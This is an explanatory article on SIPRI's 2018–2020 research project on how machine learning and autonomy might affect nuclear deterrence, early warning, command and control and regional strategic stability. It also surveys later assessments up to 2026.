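# SIPRI's project on artificial intelligence, strategic stability and nuclear risk

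## What did SIPRI set out to learn, and how did it go about it?

Between 2018 and 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran a research project called "Mapping the impact of machine learning and autonomy on strategic stability". SIPRI is an independent institute that has worked on conflict and arms control since 1966. Its researchers wanted to know how advances in artificial intelligence (AI) might change relations between nuclear-armed states, and whether those advances could make a nuclear war more likely. The project produced three volumes of essays, each on one part of the world. The final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), came out in June 2020 and combined what the researchers had learned from the regional experts with their own research on individual countries.

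Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, paid for the work. According to its *Eight Grants to Address Emerging Threats in Nuclear Security*, SIPRI's $400,000 grant was one of eight chosen from 50 proposals. Other grants in the round funded studies of hypersonic missiles, submarine hunting and cyberattacks on command systems. The foundation dates SIPRI's grant to 7 September 2017 and lists its length as 30 months. SIPRI first promised the final report for autumn 2019 but delivered it more than half a year late.

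SIPRI had published a book on arms and artificial intelligence in 1987, before the project began. Topychkanov (2020) recalls in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* that, at about the same time, an Indian minister warned the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that command and control systems were in danger of "becoming increasingly automated". India did not test nuclear weapons until 1998.

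When SIPRI announced the grant, it named Vincent Boulanin and Lora Saalman as the project's leaders. Petr Topychkanov became the third editor. Boulanin is a political scientist who works on autonomous weapons and military AI, and SIPRI's profile lists him as director of its Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme. Saalman studies China's nuclear, cyber and advanced conventional weapons. She was the first American to earn a doctorate from Tsinghua University's international relations department in Beijing, where she did all her coursework in Chinese. SIPRI now lists her as an associate senior fellow. Topychkanov worked in the Carnegie Moscow Center's nonproliferation programme from 2006 to 2017. In February 2026 IMEMO, a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, described him as a senior researcher at its Center for International Security, and he is also an associate senior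 researcher at SIPRI. Fei Su, a SIPRI researcher on China and Asian security, and Moa Peldán Carlsson, then a research assistant, co-wrote the final report with them.

### Deterrence and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation. State A holds back from attacking state B because B could still do terrible damage with whatever weapons survived. B therefore relies on the part of its arsenal that A cannot find and destroy in a first strike. Strategists call this ability to hit back a second-strike capability, and states put missiles on submarines and trucks to preserve it.

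Suppose B thinks that A's new sensors can locate B's submarines. B then has a reason in a crisis to fire before it loses them, and a reason in peacetime to build more weapons. B's belief is enough to create both pressures, even if the sensors don't work.

Boulanin and colleagues define strategic stability, "in the narrowest sense", as the absence of incentives for any state to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up its nuclear force (arms race stability). They add that states must be confident that no adversary can undermine their deterrent by nuclear, conventional or other means. The 2019 volumes defined strategic stability by this last condition alone. The later definition is easier to use in research, because outsiders can look for a changed launch policy or a growing stockpile but can't directly observe leaders' confidence. It also works better across regions. Topychkanov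 notes that scholars disagree about what stability means in South Asia, but he thinks the idea that neither side has a reason to strike first may still apply there, while the broader post-cold-war definitions seem to fit badly.

To retaliate, a state needs working warning and command systems as well as surviving weapons. Early warning systems are the satellites, radars and computers that detect an incoming attack. Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems through which leaders decide on a launch, order it and see it carried out. Alert status describes how ready the weapons are. A missile on high alert can leave within minutes, while one stored apart from its warhead takes far longer. Some states pledge no first use, meaning they will use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack.

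SIPRI's researchers defined a "nuclear weapon system" broadly, to include early warning, command and control, and intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) as well as warheads and missiles. They also looked at non-nuclear weapons that could threaten a nuclear force, such as long-range precision missiles, armed drones and missile defences. On this view, a state can disturb the nuclear balance by using AI in systems that carry no nuclear warheads.

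### Machine learning and autonomy

"Artificial intelligence" is a loose label for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human thought. The project concentrated on two things under that label.

Machine learning is a way of building software by training it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Engineers give the program many examples, and it finds statistical relationships in them. A program may need millions of pictures of buses to learn to recognize one. Armed forces want to use machine learning for reading images, sorting radar signals and spotting anomalies because it is very good at finding patterns.

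Its weaknesses come from the same source. Even the designers have trouble working out what a trained program has learned, so they cannot be sure how it will treat data unlike its training data. Boulanin and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes too small for the human eye to see made image-recognition software completely mislabel a picture. In another, software identified familiar objects, with more than 99 per cent confidence, in images that looked meaningless to people. An enemy would try to cause such mistakes. Training data can also be scarce. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency points out that many important military problems come with little data and are hard to simulate.

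Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input. People disagree about how autonomous a given system is partly because they measure different things: how closely a human supervises it, how sophisticated its decisions are, or which of its functions run by themselves. These measures can give different answers, since a machine may act unsupervised while following only simple if-then rules. Autonomous systems existed long before the machine learning boom of the 2010s, but that boom made them more capable, so the project treated autonomy and machine learning together.

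### The questions and the hypothesis

Boulanin and colleagues organized the final report around four questions:

1. What can AI do, and what capabilities could nuclear-armed states get from present and foreseeable advances?
2. Why, and how heavily, are these states investing in AI, and do they have concrete plans to use it in their nuclear forces?
3. What might military AI do to strategic stability and nuclear risk?
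4. How could states reduce or prevent the resulting dangers?

The second and third questions also cover differences between regions. The main hypothesis was that the effect of military AI would vary by region, depending on the size and sophistication of nuclear and conventional arsenals, how fast each state adopts new technology, geographic and political tensions, whether the rivals are technologically equal, and how mature their strategic relationship is.

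Technological asymmetry, one of these factors, is supposed to matter because the effect of a technology depends partly on which rival adopts it. If the stronger of two rivals uses AI to improve its forces, the weaker one may start to doubt that its weapons would survive a first strike. The same technology could restore the weaker rival's ability to hit back if it made the improvement instead.

### Workshops and desk research

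The researchers gathered expert opinion at four workshops, three regional and one to compare the regions. Each regional workshop led to a volume of essays titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, with a subtitle naming the region. Boulanin edited Volume I, *Euro-Atlantic Perspectives*, Saalman (2019) edited Volume II, *East Asian Perspectives*, and Topychkanov edited Volume III, *South Asian Perspectives*.

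| Workshop | Co-host | Participants | Resulting publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm, 22–23 May 2018 | none | over 35 | Volume I, May 2019, 14 contributors |
| Beijing, 6–7 September 2018 | China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations | over 35 | Volume II, October 2019, 13 contributors |
| Colombo, 25–26 February 2019 | Pathfinder Foundation | over 30 | Volume III, April 2020, 8 contributors |
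| New York, 8–9 May 2019 | EastWest Institute | over 25 | no separate volume; fed into the final report of June 2020 |

SIPRI reported that the Stockholm participants included academics, government representatives, and military and technical experts. They heard presentations, then split into smaller groups to discuss the risks and possible remedies. SIPRI also reported that the Beijing discussion included the South China Sea and the Korean peninsula. The Colombo discussion covered the Indian Ocean and the Indian subcontinent (SIPRI 2019). The New York meeting ended with a long session on confidence-building measures, steps such as sharing information that help states avoid misreading each other (SIPRI 2019).

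Alongside the workshops, SIPRI searched open sources on eight states: the five older nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and three that declared themselves nuclear powers later (India, Pakistan and North Korea). For each state, it described the national AI policy, the military's interest in AI, and whatever it could find about the use of AI in nuclear forces.

### How much weight the method can bear

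The best thing about the project's design is its choice of participants. Boulanin and colleagues complained that the existing literature was small, often abstract and largely Western. Each of their own workshops included Chinese, Indian, Pakistani, Russian and American participants, and this affected the content. Topychkanov reports, for instance, that Indian authors object to the term "South Asia" in nuclear matters because it leaves out China, the threat that worries India most.

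That objection also applies to the project's own layout, which splits the rivalry between China and India by putting China in the East Asian volume and India in the South Asian one. Topychkanov's contributors did discuss China, and the New York workshop compared regions, so the rivalry was underemphasized more than omitted. A larger problem is that the regional layout partly assumes the regional hypothesis, because separate groups of experts asked about separate regions will give answers that differ by region. To show that AI itself has different effects in different regions, researchers would want to use the same scenarios and the same scale everywhere.

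The workshops produced expert judgement with no measurement behind it. The essays in the first two volumes are mostly talks that the contributors revised after discussing them with each other, so agreement among fourteen contributors is weaker evidence than agreement among fourteen independent opinions. Boulanin also lists raising awareness of the subject as one of the workshops' purposes, which is a good aim but means that the organizers were informing the same people whose views they were collecting.

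Secrecy limited the desk research. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, the press release for the final report, Boulanin said that answers about when and how states would adopt AI for nuclear purposes "can only be speculative", since the states had not been open about it. The report offers "informed speculation". North Korea is the hardest case. SIPRI lists no North Korean participant at any of the four workshops, and one of the report's tables on the country lists universities that do AI research, which is only indirect evidence about its nuclear forces.

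The report leaves out Israel, although the original announcement promised to cover nine nuclear-armed states. Boulanin and colleagues explain in a footnote that Israel is not a declared nuclear power and neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons. That is a reason to expect thin evidence, but the report includes North Korea despite the thin evidence there. Omitting Israel leaves a gap in the Middle East, which SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, identifies in the preface as a place of growing nuclear rivalry.

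Carnegie has since funded another attempt, giving SIPRI a 24-month grant in September 2024 for what it describes in its grant record as a "deeper and more systematic analysis" of how AI in conventional forces might push a conflict towards nuclear use.

### Only narrow AI

The final report deals with narrow AI, meaning software for particular tasks such as recognizing objects, translating or playing games. Boulanin and colleagues set aside artificial general intelligence, a system that could match or exceed a person's understanding of the world. They wrote that even the most optimistic researchers would admit that it was likely to stay in "the realm of science fiction for the foreseeable future". In a footnote, they cited a news article about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a "singularity" by 2045, an odd source for this claim because Kurzweil gave a specific date.

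The distinction between narrow and general AI has not held up well, because a single commercial model can now recognize objects, translate, play games and write software. In February 2026, SIPRI's Boulanin was on a panel at a summit on military AI in Spain about "agentic AI", systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. By September 2026, AI was on the agenda at a presidential summit between China and the United States, which SIPRI discussed that November in the essay *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026). The report's warnings about brittle software therefore need checking against newer systems, but its argument that a state may react to a rival's AI out of fear alone does not depend on the AI being narrow.

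## What would AI change in early warning and in nuclear command and control?

Nuclear forces relied on automation long before machine learning. Boulanin and colleagues trace it to the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to be able to launch on warning, firing back after detecting an attack but before the warheads landed. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. Computers processed radar data quickly, which left leaders more of that time to decide. Both states also automated parts of missile targeting, bomber refuelling and the planning for sending launch orders. Topychkanov, in his essay on Russia in Volume I, cites estimates that up to the early 1970s, Soviet research on missile defence and early warning cost more than the country's missile and space programmes combined.

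Sensors were crude and computer chips failed, so both sides kept people between the sensors and the launch order.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts displayed a massive Soviet strike. Missile crews received a preliminary warning and the air defence interceptors went on alert. Senior officers then checked the raw satellite and radar data, which showed no attack. The screens had been displaying a war exercise. John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, who wrote the Cold War chapter of Volume I, attributes the error to a tape loaded by mistake.

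At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the American warning centre telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 incoming missiles. A second call raised the number to 2200. In a third call, he learned it was a false alarm. A chip costing less than a dollar had failed, and once again the raw data revealed the error.

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, checked other intelligence with his team and could not tell whether the missiles were real. He reported a false alarm anyway, because he knew the system's faults and didn't believe anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellites had registered a reflection off clouds as missile plumes.

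Independent sensors revealed both American errors. Petrov caught the Soviet one by thinking about what a real American attack would look like, which no sensor measured. But Topychkanov points out that Petrov had no authority to launch anything and that the other Soviet sources did not support the alert, so his superiors might have caught the mistake too. Topychkanov still thinks the risk of a mistaken order was high at the time.

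### Perimetr and its human operators

The Soviet Union took automation furthest in Perimetr, which Western writers usually call Dead Hand. Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, and in 1985 they brought the system into service to make sure that retaliation would follow. Boulanin and colleagues take their account of its logic from the journalist David Hoffman. Three conditions had to hold:

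1. Someone had switched the system on.
2. A nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil.
3. The communications link to the General Staff was dead.

If all three conditions held, Perimetr passed launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, who would then fire rockets that broadcast launch orders to silos, submarines and bombers. If the link still worked, Perimetr did nothing, because the leaders were presumably alive and could decide for themselves. Borrie adds that the evidence of a strike could include seismic, radiation and air-pressure readings.

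In this version, a person in the bunker must act before any missile is launched, but that may be a weak safeguard. Hoffman suggested that officers who had drilled the checklist repeatedly would follow it, as "just another cog in an automatic, regimented system". Borrie sees the same danger in the United States, where officers in 1980 followed the procedures for responding to an attack when they arguably should have seen that the system was faulty.

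Topychkanov describes a different sequence. Either a person or the sensor data can put Perimetr on alert. It then sends a yes-or-no query to the General Staff, which consults the president if he is alive and reachable. If no reply comes, the query goes to the nuclear briefcase, and after that to any command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces. If nobody answers at any of these stages, retaliation begins, whereas in Hoffman's account the bunker crew decides what to do when Moscow is silent. Authorized commanders can cancel at any stage, so Topychkanov counts this as keeping a human in the loop, although he grants that the design allows fully automated operation.

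Experts also disagree about how much of Perimetr ever worked. *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a book that Pavel Podvig edited, credits it only with the command rockets, while Valery Yarynich, a former officer of the rocket forces, described a complete working system. Russia froze Perimetr in 1995, but the commander of the rocket forces said in 2011 that it was operational again.

Whatever its faults, Perimetr had one advantage over launch on warning because it required nuclear explosions before it would launch. A Soviet leader who doubted a warning could switch it on instead of launching immediately, and a reflection off clouds should not have triggered it. The United States built similar command rockets but never connected them to such a system because it feared an accident.

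### What machine learning could add

Boulanin and colleagues expected machine learning to help most with early warning and with intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. It could make sensors better at recognizing what they detect. For example, a surveillance drone might process its own images and pick out an unusual movement of troops or weapons. Machine learning could also search collections of intelligence too large for people to go through, and find links between different kinds of data. An early example was Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used machine learning to analyse video from counter-insurgency operations. It could also help commanders predict whether an adversary was about to deploy or use nuclear weapons. A government might one day cite such a forecast as grounds for striking first.

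Better sensing is the most plausible of these benefits. Page Stoutland of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, argued in Volume I that improved processing in warning radars could help distinguish threats from harmless objects, making a mistaken launch less likely. He also asked whether officials would be comfortable acting on a warning if nobody could explain in simple terms how the software had produced it.

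Predictions are much harder to trust, because there have been very few nuclear crises to train software on and no nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed state. In *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI background paper (2024), Vladislav Chernavskikh warns that this scarcity of data makes errors more likely when commanders use advanced AI to support decisions.

Boulanin and colleagues expected little near-term change in command and control, because these systems were already heavily automated and ordinary rule-based software could automate them further if a state wanted that. They also considered machine-learning software too opaque and unpredictable for a task in which an error could start a nuclear war. The people who run nuclear forces are also conservative about computers. In 2016 the American forces still used 8-inch floppy disks to coordinate nuclear operations, and the Pentagon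 explained that the system "still works". It reportedly replaced the disks in 2019.

Boulanin and colleagues saw room for smaller improvements. Machine learning could help protect command networks from cyberattack and jamming, or help planners manage their forces. Long-endurance drones could relay messages if satellite links failed.

Two American experts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, opposed keeping AI out of the launch decision. Their August 2019 article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" called for an automated American command system based on AI. They argued that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. The idea of full automation seems to have made everyone at SIPRI's workshops uncomfortable.

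Lowther and McGiffin identified a real problem, but their comparison with Perimetr is misleading. Perimetr could wait for explosions because its purpose was revenge. A system meant to cope with a short warning time would presumably have to act on warnings of an attack, and such warnings were false in 1979, 1980 and 1983. Work on what automation might do for deterrence continues, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) considers how AI could make nuclear threats more effective.

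### How supervision fails

Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person can tell when the machine is wrong. The workshops discussed this as a problem of accidental escalation, in which an unplanned event, such as a malfunction, pushes a conflict across a threshold. Boulanin and colleagues describe a trap in which commanders adopt automation to gain time, but automation speeds up the fighting, leaving them less time and a stronger reason to automate. SIPRI (2025) repeated the concern five years later, warning that pressure for faster reactions could lead to miscalculation and error.

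Familiar failures in supervising automation include automation bias, in which people accept the system's output without checking it, and trusting the system too little. Boulanin and colleagues' example of too little trust is the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

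An operator who has spent hours watching a machine do the work may also have to take over in seconds without a clear idea of what is going on, which engineers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Boulanin and colleagues blame it for two incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq in which American Patriot missile batteries fired on friendly aircraft.

These failures need different remedies, some of which conflict. Training operators to doubt the machine may reduce automation bias, but it could also produce more cases like the *Vincennes*.

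### Could the Petrov incident happen again?

Participants at the Stockholm and New York workshops applied these ideas to a hypothetical modern Petrov incident in which an early-warning system that uses machine learning wrongly reports an attack and commanders have minutes to decide what to do.

Some participants feared that operators might see no need to check the system because they would know it was better than the old one. Borrie writes that Petrov had a healthy scepticism towards his equipment, and suggests that people who have grown used to reliable phones and virtual assistants may have less.

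A Russian expert replied that "Petrov incidents actually happen all the time" and that nuclear-armed states had learned to deal with them. According to Boulanin and colleagues, he said that these states would not authorize a launch based on an alert from one system, or even one type of system, and would check it against others. With machine learning, that would probably mean using several warning systems with different algorithms and training data.

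Other participants doubted that every state would be so careful. They thought an insecure state might lack the money or the will for such safeguards and put immature software into service, and they repeatedly named North Korea as an example. In 2020, however, North Korea, India and Pakistan reportedly had neither early-warning systems nor operationally deployed nuclear weapons, so a false alarm of this kind seemed unlikely in those countries except in a deep crisis or a war.

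Another objection, which also applies to rich states, is that as warning systems become more complex, officers may be unable to tell whether an alert comes from a real attack, a malfunction or false data fed in by an enemy. One expert concluded that the people who run early warning should be separate from those who authorize a launch.

The Russian expert's argument depends on the systems making different mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two detectors raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in 10,000 days. But if engineers trained both on the same data, and that data lacked some rare pattern of light on clouds, both detectors will misread that pattern at the same time.

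| Share of each detector's false alarms due to the common blind spot | How often both raise a false alarm on the same day |
|---|---|
| None | About every 27 years |
| One in twenty | About every four and a half years |
| Half | About every 200 days |

Even a small overlap in their errors removes most of the benefit of a second detector. Such overlap is likely because nobody has recordings of a real nuclear attack, so a state's engineers would probably train all their detectors on the same limited stock of missile tests and simulations. Using radars alongside satellites helps, since they measure different things. But if one program combines the data from both, a fault in that program could mislead everyone who relies on it. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could go back to the raw data, and their successors would need to be able to do the same quickly.

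Cross-checking also makes a missed attack more likely. If two detectors each independently miss one real attack in ten, a system that requires both to agree will miss 19 in a hundred. A state that fears missing an attack more than it fears a false alarm will be tempted to relax that requirement. This may matter for China. Boulanin and colleagues found that Chinese technical and strategic writers dwell on the shortcomings of their country's early warning, and Saalman had already titled a 2018 essay on China's nuclear posture "Fear of false negatives".

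### What the researchers could find in 2020

For each country, Boulanin and colleagues compiled a table of AI projects relevant to nuclear deterrence. These are the main entries on warning and command for the three largest nuclear powers:

| State | Early warning and ISR | Command and control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Project Maven and a swarm of up to 100 small drones, in development; the Orca underwater vehicle, in production | Deep Green, a planning aid for commanders, and a tool for managing the nuclear stockpile, both in development |
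| Russia | Data collection at the National Defence Operations Centre and an aircraft system that detects submarines and other targets, both deployed; an early-warning radar, in development | Perimetr, deployed |
| China | A long-range radar, in development; a supersonic surveillance drone, in production, with unclear use of AI | A joint-operations command system based on a study of Deep Green, in production |

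The evidence behind the table is thinner than the table makes it look. None of the American entries is a missile-warning system, and Maven began as a counter-insurgency project. Perimetr belongs in the table only if a set of if–then rules counts as AI. The researchers listed AI as in use in the Chinese radar but left the space for details blank. A Russian general said in 2018 that an upgraded bomber "has artificial intelligence", but Boulanin and colleagues could not establish whether it did or what the AI was for.

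SIPRI's researchers were more confident about the general picture. The AI that American forces used was traditional, hand-coded software. Russia's armed forces wanted machine learning to analyse satellite images and data from warning radars, but the technology seemed to remain separate from strategic command. In China the researchers found only "anecdotal evidence" of military AI across capability areas, and no official confirmation that it would have a role in the future nuclear arsenal. Because all three governments had said little about AI in their nuclear forces, the researchers had to infer some of the governments' views from diplomatic statements about autonomous conventional weapons.

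### Has adoption been "slow and steady"?

Boulanin and colleagues forecast a "slow and steady" incorporation of AI into nuclear weapon systems. Four years later, Chernavskikh found plenty of interest but little sign of finished systems. Missile warning still relied on rule-based software that identified a launch, calculated its trajectory and passed the result to people to validate. The United States was exploring AI for missile defence and preparing to spend heavily on labelling data to train software on satellite images. Russia was reportedly developing an AI control capability for its S-500 air-defence system. China was reportedly using Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, to improve combat simulations and support decisions. Chernavskikh cautioned against treating any of the projects he surveyed as fully operational advanced AI.

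He also found that officials and experts in all three countries had doubts. Kathleen Hicks, then the American deputy defence secretary, said in 2023 that most commercial systems built on language models were not mature enough to meet the Pentagon's principles. Researchers at Russia's defence ministry saw the opacity and poor controllability of AI models as a major obstacle to using them in the Strategic Rocket Forces. Chinese defence experts complained that their armed forces could not yet develop AI that was trustworthy enough. SIPRI's researchers had raised the same objections in 2020. Larger models made the problem of opacity worse, because a model with billions of parameters can do more, but it is harder to trace how it reaches an answer.

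The newer evidence is mostly American. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing American early-warning systems as semi-automated and suggests that AI could improve how warnings are processed, verified and presented. The United States is modernizing its nuclear command system, so whether to use AI in it is a practical question. *IST at STRATCOM* (Cortino, 2026) describes how a team from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, took its early findings on AI in nuclear command to a symposium held by US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) discusses how to put human control into practice.

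AI is easier to introduce in support work. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help*, the Air Force was looking in August 2026 for a single AI interface to its Minuteman III missile maintenance records, which are spread across some 60 disconnected systems. A mistake in handling those records could be expensive, but it would not give a president a false warning of a missile attack.

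As far as outsiders can see, the forecast of slow adoption has held up for the systems that run from warning to launch. But a secret deployment in Russia or China would leave the same public record as no deployment. Whether adoption has been "steady" is harder to judge, because nobody outside these governments has observations of it over time.

The forecast also covered intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), where it was less accurate. Chernavskikh reports that the US Navy and the Pentagon's innovation unit took just one year to build commercial machine learning for detecting threats into existing underwater vehicles. Such software can influence a nuclear decision without being part of the command system, because it affects what decision-makers believe is happening.

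## Could AI unsettle nuclear deterrence, and does the answer differ by region?

Boulanin and colleagues concluded that AI could stabilize or destabilize nuclear deterrence, depending on who used it and for what. It could make a state more confident in its own ability to retaliate, or threaten a rival's ability to do so.

Besides better early warning and better-protected command networks, they thought AI could help with harder-to-destroy delivery systems, more realistic wargames and new ways of checking arms control agreements. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban, for example, was working towards using machine learning in its monitoring system. They also named four uses that could upset deterrence:

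1. **Remote sensing.** Drones and other sensors might find the submarines that a state relies on for retaliation.
2. **Conventional strikes on nuclear forces.** Better-guided missiles, stealthy drones and cyberattacks might disable nuclear weapons or their command systems without using a nuclear warhead.
3. **Missile defence and similar defences.** A state that can no longer get through with conventional weapons might turn to low-yield nuclear ones.
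4. **Autonomous nuclear delivery.** A drone carrying a nuclear warhead might malfunction, or an enemy might hack or deceive it.

Unmanned submarines and hypersonic weapons count as both helpful and harmful in this scheme. They are hard to destroy, which makes retaliation more certain, but drones in particular are also harder for people to control. A smaller temptation to strike first is hard to weigh against a larger risk of accident, and Boulanin and colleagues thought it was too early to determine AI's net effect.

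### Could AI find missile submarines?

Nuclear-armed submarines are the hardest nuclear forces for an enemy to find. The Swiss scholar Jean-Marc Rickli argued in Volume I that deterrence became stable only when submarines began to carry nuclear missiles, and he feared that AI could undo that stability. Autonomous vessels need no crew, so a navy might be able to afford many of them. Software could combine their sensor readings, pick out a submarine and help the vessels follow it. A state that could follow every enemy submarine could sink them all at the start of a war.

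The German scholar Frank Sauer gave the example of Sea Hunter, an unmanned three-hulled ship that the US Navy was testing in 2019. But he noted that experts hotly dispute whether such ships could make the oceans transparent.

According to Boulanin and colleagues, naval specialists regard the idea with "extreme scepticism", for two reasons. Water muffles and distorts the signals that reveal a submarine, and software can't recover a signal that never reaches the sensor. It is also difficult to fit useful sensors to small vehicles and get them to the right place. If, for illustration, a drone could detect a submarine ten kilometres away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres. A navy would then need nearly 32,000 drones to cover ten million square kilometres, about a quarter of the North Atlantic.

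The same navy would need five to watch a strait 100 kilometres wide. This is the part of the argument that withstands the objections, because submarines have to leave port and often have to pass through narrow waters, where a line of drones could raise the alarm. Following a submarine after that is harder because crews already have procedures for evading pursuers.

The worry that an enemy could trail missile submarines is greatest for China, France, India and Britain, which have few of them and must send them along routes that an enemy could monitor. If an enemy has a 50 per cent chance of trailing each submarine at sea, independently of the others, it has a 50 per cent chance of trailing a state's entire force at sea when that force is one submarine, and a 1 in 256 chance when it is eight. Chinese experts add that their submarines are noisy and that the South China Sea is shallow.

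Better detection could also reduce the risk of a navy sinking a nuclear-armed submarine by mistake. Li Xiang, a Chinese contributor to Volume II, pointed out that this might happen during a hunt for ordinary submarines, and thought AI could help crews tell the two kinds apart.

### Why fear can be enough

Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show what software a weapon runs, and a remotely piloted drone may look the same from outside as an autonomous one. Even an inspection might not reveal the difference because, as Nishida Michiru of Japan observed in Volume II, the owner could swap the software before the inspectors arrived and swap it back after they left. A state therefore has to guess what its rival's AI can do, and it may act on a wrong guess.

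Boulanin and colleagues described five things a frightened state might do. The first is to race for AI itself, perhaps fielding unsafe systems for fear of being left behind. By 2020, six nuclear-armed states had published policies that showed an ambition to compete in AI, but none clearly linked AI to nuclear deterrence.

A state might instead build more nuclear weapons. In SIPRI's June 2025 paper *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer wrote that worry about advanced American conventional forces probably contributed to China's nuclear build-up. They expected those forces to become more autonomous.

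A third reaction is to change nuclear doctrine, for example by dropping a pledge of no first use. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might lead Russia to use nuclear weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect this with Russian concern over drone incursions during the war in Ukraine, so in this case Russia was reacting to weapons it had seen in use.

Fourth, a state might raise the alert status of its weapons, leaving its leaders less time to think. Participants in SIPRI's workshops doubted that fear of AI alone would cause this.

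They thought it unlikely that any major nuclear power would react in the last way, by automating the launch decision, though they could imagine North Korea being tempted. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said in some form that humans will stay in control of nuclear use.

The argument from fear is plausible but hard to test, because China has several reasons to build missiles and its government is unlikely to disclose how much each reason matters. Uncertainty may also restrain a potential attacker. A leader considering a disarming strike would have to trust that untested software had found nearly every enemy weapon, and a few missed submarines could destroy several of the attacker's cities.

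### Russia and the United States

In 2020, only Russia and the United States had deployed nuclear weapons that they could launch within minutes. Topychkanov explains in Volume I why Russia could feel exposed despite the size of its arsenal. It had about 6850 warheads in 2018, compared with 39,197 in 1985. Only some would survive an American first strike, and missile defences might stop some of those. He thought these risks had led the Russian authorities to contemplate an offensive posture, with a limited nuclear strike early in a conflict. AI plays a fairly small part in his account, which rests mostly on missiles in Europe, missile defences and the collapse of a treaty.

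AI matters more for Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that could carry a nuclear warhead. Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist, saw it as a product of Russia's relative insecurity. It could wait off an enemy's coast indefinitely, and American submarines would struggle to find it. American commanders, who had more confidence in their own forces, wanted a crew aboard any nuclear bomber. Topychkanov doubted that Russia could keep Poseidon under reliable control in combat without revealing its movements.

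Horowitz thought the greatest danger might come from conventional war. If AI lets one side win "at machine speed", a government that expects to lose within hours may let its commanders use nuclear weapons early, or strike first. He added that any technology that speeds up war, including hypersonic missiles, could have this effect.

### China and North Korea

China has relied on a small force of mobile missiles and on its enemies' doubt that they could find every one. Li feared that American AI would remove this doubt. He cited researchers at the University of Missouri who trained a program on 2200 satellite images of air-defence missile sites. The program found Chinese sites with about 90 per cent accuracy in 42 minutes, a search that would take a person nearly 60 hours.

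The gain in speed is impressive, but it is weak evidence that a disarming strike could succeed. The program looked for air-defence sites and had trouble with camouflage, while mobile nuclear launchers move and hide. An attacker that found 90 of 100 launchers would still face the other ten. Li's prediction depends less on these details than on how Beijing interprets them. He expected China to respond by raising its alert level, after which both sides would be more inclined to strike first.

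A Chinese participant at the Beijing workshop said that American advances could turn China's second strike into a "third strike". He meant that China might suffer several attacks in a row and have nothing left to retaliate with, so it would have to take countermeasures beforehand. Saalman thought China's new weapons already pointed to a more offensive stance, although its official no-first-use policy had not changed.

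Saalman considered North Korea the state with the most pervasive fear of decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. That fear could push it towards faster and more automated responses. But the workshop experts seemed to agree that North Korea's AI would not change the balance of deterrence. They worried more that a crude autonomous weapon would malfunction or be hacked.

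### India and Pakistan

India has stronger conventional forces than Pakistan and has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan signals that it might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. A Pakistani participant told SIPRI's researchers that, for these reasons, Pakistan would probably be the one to escalate inadvertently, by taking a deliberate step without foreseeing that India would regard it as crossing a threshold.

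The researchers did not find this credible in the near term, because India and Pakistan were only beginning to adopt armed drones and both had shown restraint. In February 2019, after a suicide attack killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, each bombed the other's territory, reportedly without changing the alert status of its nuclear weapons. The first reason no longer applies, since the two countries attacked each other with drones and missiles in May 2025. That conflict ended after four days without nuclear use, so the second reason still applies so far.

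Indian and Pakistani participants also worried about disinformation. Armed groups such as Jaish-e-Mohammed reportedly have an interest in keeping the two countries hostile, and a crisis could begin if only one government believed a false story. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that neighbours have less time to decide how to respond, because missiles arrive sooner.

### Does AI destabilize where it widens asymmetry?

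The regional evidence partly supports the project's rule that AI is most dangerous when it helps the stronger side. The rule fits both Li's account of China and the 2025 judgement by Chernavskikh and Palayer that large, varied arsenals should remain relatively secure while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

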